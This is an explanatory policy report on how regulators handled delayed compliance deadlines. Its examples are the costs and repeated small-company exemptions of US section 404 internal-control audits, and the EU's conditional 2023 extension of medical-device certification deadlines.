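By 2007, published surveys put the yearly cost of section 404 at between $860,000 and $5.4 million per company. Even the lowest figure is almost five times the implied first-year prediction. This comparison overstates how wrong the prediction was, because only larger companies had to comply by then and their costs included audits.

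In a later survey, economists at the SEC (2009) found that companies with a controls audit spent an average of $2.87 million in the year before reforms in 2007, of which they attributed $821,000 to the auditor's fee. The remaining $2 million or so went on the kind of work the SEC had expected to cost $91,000, even though many of these companies were past their expensive first year. The prediction was closer for companies that only had to produce the managers' report. Their median cost was $162,000 in the year after the reforms, although the SEC had expected small companies to spend well below the average.

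Some of this spending was overdue, because companies already had a legal duty to maintain adequate controls and some had neglected it. It is debatable whether to count this overdue spending as a cost of the new law, but anyone who does should also count the benefit of the repaired controls.

The PCAOB's first standard also made audits expensive. Kinney and Shepardson (2009), whom the SEC economists cite, found that total audit fees rose by an average of 114% for companies that had their first controls audit in 2004. The increase was 100% in 2005 and 91% in 2006.

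In 2007, the PCAOB replaced the standard and the SEC published guidance for managers. Auditors could focus on the most important controls, test less at simpler companies and rely more on work the company had already done. The average fee increase for first-time companies fell to 54% that year.

| Cost per company with a controls audit | Year before the reforms | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | $2.87 million | $2.33 million |
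| Median total | $1.19 million | $1.04 million |
| Average auditor's fee for controls | $821,000 | $652,000 |
| Average total, companies below $75 million | $769,000 | $690,000 (not a statistically significant fall) |

The reforms probably account for only part of these savings. The figures are companies' own estimates, and some auditors told the SEC that experience had reduced costs more than the new rules had. The smaller fee increases for companies having their first controls audit are better evidence that the reforms helped, since those companies had no experience of such audits, though their auditors did. But the SEC economists found no significant fall in these companies' total costs, so small companies still waiting to start could not count on large savings.

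### What the exemption did

Investors and companies disagreed about whether the audit was worth its cost. SEC staff interviewed 30 investors, lenders, analysts and credit raters, most of whom thought the auditor's report added something to the managers' own. They generally didn't think the benefits depended on a company's size, but none of the investors or analysts followed companies below $75 million. Most of the company executives who answered the SEC economists' question thought the costs outweighed the benefits, even though 73% reported better controls.

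In 2011, SEC staff advised against extending the exemption to mid-sized companies. Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011) reports that the staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection. Congress widened the exemption anyway in 2012, giving many newly listed companies up to five years without a controls audit. In 2020, the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a public float below $700 million.

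The exemption saves companies money. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) followed 98 companies that lost it between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared for the change. The sample was too small to represent all companies.

It is harder to tell whether exempt companies' accounts became less reliable. One measure is how often companies have to correct published accounts. GAO reproduces the SEC's figures for serious corrections from 2014 to 2016.

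| Type of company | Controls audit | Companies making a serious correction, yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | No | 2.5% |
| Mid-sized | Yes | 2.7% |
| Largest | Yes | 1.5% |
| Newly listed, with the 2012 exemption | No | 4.0% |

The smaller exempt companies did no worse than the mid-sized audited ones. That could mean the audit adds little, or that some of the exempt companies' errors went undetected. The newly listed companies did worse, but they were younger, which may explain the difference. A fairer test would compare companies just above and just below the size threshold.

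GAO also examined 100 corrections from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and a material weakness, compared with 59% of the 44 audited ones. The gap could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. The sample also doesn't show how many exempt companies needed no correction.

Audits of internal controls can give investors a useful early warning, but they miss many problems. In a 2023 study that GAO reviewed, auditors had warned about controls at only 34% of the companies that later corrected their accounts, and had given the rest a favourable opinion. A 2017 study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported a material weakness in controls beforehand in 36 of them.

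Several other studies found that newly listed companies paid more to raise money after the 2012 law. For example, they sold their first shares further below the price at which the shares then traded. Investors may have wanted compensation for knowing less about these companies. But the law relaxed several disclosure rules at once, so the studies can't show how much of the extra cost came from the missing audit.

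### The 2026 proposal

In June 2025, House subcommittee chair Ann Wagner called the controls audit "duplicative", according to PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets*. The SEC proposed a much wider exemption on 19 May 2026. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row would need the audit, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) adds that every newly listed company, however large, would get at least five years without the audit.

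The SEC estimates that 80.8% of companies filing on domestic forms would be exempt from audits of their internal controls, according to the National Law Review. These companies account for only 6.5% of the total public float, so most of the money in the market would still be in companies subject to the audits. That is a reasonable argument for a high threshold, but it does little to reassure people who invest in the smaller companies.

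Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that Congress had designed the relief for new companies as a temporary "on-ramp". Under the proposal, a company that stayed below $2 billion could remain exempt for good. The SEC was still finalising its 2026 rules in mid-October, according to Ouseph (2026), in *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?*

### Who pays the auditors and who checks them

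A company pays its own auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The PCAOB counters this by inspecting audit firms and penalising those that break its rules. Inspections can reveal whether an auditor did the work properly, which the Illinois ban on financial ties between a developer and its auditor can't do.

Inspections can also make audits more expensive. One company director told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. To predict the cost of an AI audit, legislators would therefore need to know how strict inspections of the auditors will be, as well as what the law requires.

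The inspectors' own rules can change too. In 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

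Audit firms have a financial stake in the size of the exemption. In *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, Umesh (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees from the SEC's proposal. So their evidence that audits protect investors needs as much scrutiny as companies' evidence that audits cost too much.

### How the delay became permanent

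The SEC had a plausible reason for each extension it explained, and one clear benefit of waiting was that small companies never had to undergo an audit under the expensive first standard. But the SEC didn't say how low the cost would have to fall before small companies' audits began, so it could find a new reason to wait each time.

The delay also kept the SEC from getting the evidence it was waiting for. When its economists studied costs in 2009, they had usable answers from only about 100 small companies with a controls audit. These companies had either volunteered for the audit or once been large enough to need it, so the economists warned against generalizing from them to other small companies. The SEC could have learned more by requiring audits at a sample of small companies first.

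Repeated extensions penalised companies that prepared on time. Some small companies told the economists that they had started work and spent money before the SEC announced an extension. After a few extensions, a sensible manager might ignore the next deadline, even if the SEC had told companies not to slow down.

The 2012 relief for new companies had a firmer limit, because each company's exemption ended after five years at most. Companies could plan for that date, and the SEC did not have to decide every year whether companies were ready.

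The SEC also split the original duty in 2006, separating managers' reports on internal controls from the audit. Small companies' managers have had to report since the end of 2007, and the 2010 exemption removed only the audit requirement.

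## Medical devices: extending deadlines when certifiers were short

In 2023, the EU gave makers of medical devices up to four and a half more years to meet stricter rules, but only if they applied to a certifier and signed a contract with it by set dates. The SEC attached no conditions to the extra time it gave small companies, and the EU attached none like these when it postponed its high-risk AI rules in 2026.

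### The implant scandal and the new law

In 2010, French authorities discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had its implants. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system. Its inspectors announced their visits in advance, and the company hid the silicone from them.

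A device maker chooses and pays its notified body, a private certifier authorised by a national authority. For a pacemaker, the notified body examines the maker's quality management system and the technical and clinical evidence. The maker can then put the CE mark on the pacemaker and sell it across the EU. The notified body keeps checking the company after that. Most of the simplest products, such as sticking plasters, don't need a notified body.

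The EU responded to the scandal with *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. It requires stronger clinical evidence and closer supervision of notified bodies. It also covers devices already on sale, so their makers had to get them recertified. Some products, such as reusable surgical instruments, needed a notified body for the first time.

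The regulation was due to apply from 26 May 2020. Makers could keep selling devices with old certificates until May 2024 at the latest, as long as the devices still met the old rules and their design and purpose did not change significantly. During the pandemic, the EU moved the start to May 2021 but kept the 2024 end date, which shortened the transition from four years to three.

### How the shortage arose

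On its start date, the regulation cancelled the authorisations that notified bodies held under the old rules. Bodies that wanted to continue had to apply again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) reports that authorising one took an average of 842 days. At that pace, a body that applied on the day the EU adopted the regulation would have been authorised about ten months before the original start date. By January 2023, national authorities had authorised 36 bodies and were still processing 26 applications.

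The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys notified bodies for the Commission, shows how far certificates lagged behind applications.

| End of month | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
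| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

At the start of 2023, about 21,400 old certificates were due to expire by 26 May 2024, roughly 17,100 of them in the last five months of that period. Notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by then.

Certification was also slow. In the February 2026 survey, 62% of the bodies that had certified a quality system said it took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract. When the product also needed its own certificate, 41% of bodies needed more than 18 months. A maker that signed a contract in January 2023 had about 16 months before the deadline. If certification took as long then, that might have been enough time to certify its quality system, but often not its product as well.

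### Late officials and late applicants

The Commission wrote that healthcare professionals, patients, academics, industry and notified bodies had all urgently called for action. Healthcare professionals reported an imminent risk of shortages, and notified bodies supplied the forecasts. Parliament's health committee asked for an urgent amendment, and almost all national governments supported one. Because of the urgency, the Commission held no broad public consultation and prepared no new impact assessment. It grouped the calls together without explaining how their arguments differed.

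Its best evidence was therefore the count of certificates, which did not depend on manufacturers' accounts of their own difficulties. But the count could not show who caused the delay. The Commission blamed both sides, writing that notified bodies had too little capacity and that many manufacturers, especially smaller ones, were not ready.

Later surveys support the second part of that explanation. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of results published in August 2025, reports that manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time a certification took and notified bodies for 42%. In October 2022, 22 of 32 notified bodies said that at most half of the applications they received were complete. In February 2026, 38 of 52 said the same, which suggests that manufacturers' paperwork had barely improved.

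These figures come from the notified bodies, which have a reason to blame manufacturers. Governments also share the blame for the delays, because they took more than two years to authorise a typical body. Even a manufacturer with a perfect application could still have had to wait.

### What the 2023 extension required

The Commission proposed the extension on 6 January 2023, and the EU adopted it on 15 March. The riskiest devices got the least extra time.

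| Type of device | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk devices (class III) and most class IIb implants | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 |
| Other devices that need a notified body, including fillings, screws and similar well-established implants | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2028 |

The Commission also proposed giving makers of custom-made class III implants until 26 May 2026 to get a certificate. Many of these makers were small companies that had never needed a notified body.

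To use the new dates, a maker had to meet all of these conditions:

- The device still met the old rules, and its design and purpose had not changed significantly.
- The device did not pose an unacceptable risk to health or safety.
- By 26 May 2024, the maker had a quality management system that met the new regulation.
- By 26 May 2024, the maker had applied to a notified body to certify the device or its replacement.
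- By 26 September 2024, the maker and the notified body had signed a written agreement.

If a certificate had already expired, the maker generally needed to have signed an agreement before the expiry date. An exemption or order from a national authority could take the place of the agreement.

Suppose two companies sold infusion pumps whose old certificates were valid until May 2024. The first applied in March 2024 and signed an agreement in August. It could keep selling its pump until the end of 2028, even if the notified body took three years to assess it. The second applied in July 2024, after the deadline, so it had to stop putting new pumps on the market until it had a new certificate.

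A maker decides when to apply but can't control how fast a notified body works, so the law penalised late applications but not slow assessments. Getting an agreement was harder than applying, because a notified body had to accept the work.

Customers and officials could also check whether a maker qualified. *Notified Body Confirmation Letter* (2023), a template from the notified bodies' association Team-NB, lets a notified body confirm the maker's application, their agreement and its own supervision of the devices. It recommends including contact details so that readers can verify the letter.

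The quality-system condition was weaker. Nobody had to inspect the system by the deadline, because the Commission treated an application as implicit confirmation that the system met the rules.

### Did the conditions work?

The application deadline clearly prompted manufacturers to act. The table below gives the increase in the surveys' running totals for each two-month period.

| Two months ending | New applications | New written agreements |
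|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 1,336 | 616 |
| April 2024 | 2,849 | 1,322 |
| June 2024 | 2,944 | 1,717 |
| August 2024 | 818 | 1,032 |
| October 2024 | 1,197 | 1,334 |

Applications more than doubled as the May deadline approached and fell sharply after it. Agreements stayed high until the September deadline. The totals include applications to change existing certificates, and a few newly authorised bodies joined the survey during this period, but neither is likely to explain such a sharp rise and fall.

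The four months between the two deadlines were usually enough. According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 65% of applications led to an agreement within two months, although about 1,300 took more than six months.

The conditions did less to get devices certified. By February 2026, 22 months before the first of the new deadlines, notified bodies had issued roughly 18,000 certificates under the new regulation. Only about 9,700 of these were first-time certificates, less than half the number of old certificates that had been due to expire. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because makers can drop or replace products.

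The pace of certification has also stopped rising. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows that its members, which do about four-fifths of this work, issued about 4,800 certificates in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025.

By February 2026, notified bodies had cited a shortage of staff only 30 times as a reason for refusing an application, compared with 131 times for incomplete applications. However, the survey behind these figures does not count companies that a busy notified body may have turned away before they formally applied.

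### Diagnostic tests and the proposed reform

A separate EU regulation on diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV and COVID-19, began to apply in May 2022. Four months earlier, the EU had extended the transition to May 2025 for the riskiest tests and to as late as May 2027 for others. That extension did not require makers to apply for certification by a set date.

After the Commission proposed the 2023 device extension, a law firm warned on JD Supra that makers of diagnostic tests might need similar help because few notified bodies could certify their products. In June 2024, the EU again extended the deadlines for these tests, to the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 depending on the test's risk, this time with conditions similar to those for devices.

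By then, many politicians wanted to change the rules themselves. Fortuna (2024), in *European Parliament softens stance on overhaul of medical device rules*, reports that Parliament called for reform in October 2024 but removed the timetable. Liberals, greens and socialists had wanted a thorough evaluation first.

The European Commission published its reform in December 2025, as it was finishing that evaluation. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called the repeated extensions "only a short-term solution" that could not fix the underlying problems. The evaluation found that the regulations were making devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost. Makers also could not predict how long certification would take.

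Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the main changes for devices, including looser risk classes for some products, predictable timelines for notified bodies and an end to fixed five-year recertification. The reform would also change how the AI Act covers medical devices.

In early December 2026, Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. National governments agreed their own position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV certification companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements would leave gaps in safety. It suggested reducing checks only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Its members earn money from these checks, but its suggestion would also give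 them fewer checks to do.

### Preventing shortages or rewarding delay?

The extension probably kept many devices on the market. The notified bodies' forecast of 7,000 certificates by May 2024 was close, since the total passed that number around the beginning of March and reached 8,900 by the end of June. Without more time, well over half of the old certificates would have expired without a replacement. National authorities had been letting some devices stay on sale case by case, but they could hardly have done so for 17,000 certificates in five months.

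An expired certificate does not always cause a shortage, because a hospital may be able to buy a similar device from another company. The Commission did not estimate how many devices had no substitute. The extension did not keep every product on the market. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules.

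The extension also rewarded companies that had waited. A maker that had not applied by January 2023, more than five years after the EU adopted the regulation, got another 16 months just to apply. Applications more than tripled between October 2022 and June 2024. Some of those companies may have been unable to find a notified body earlier, but the rush before the deadline suggests that many could have applied sooner.

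Companies that prepared early paid for the new evidence while their competitors kept selling under old certificates. A maker certified in June 2021 would have to renew its five-year certificate in June 2026, two and a half years before a competitor with a lower-risk device needed its first certificate under the new rules. If the reform passes, the slower company may also face lighter rules. But a company that waited could not significantly change its device without losing the extension, so patients might have to wait longer for a better design.

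The EU could have limited the extension to manufacturers that had applied before the Commission proposed it. That would have rewarded early applicants, but patients would have lost access to late applicants' devices. A fee for late applications would have penalised those manufacturers without removing their products. The EU could also have set a deadline for completing each application, since the existing conditions required manufacturers to apply but not to complete their applications.
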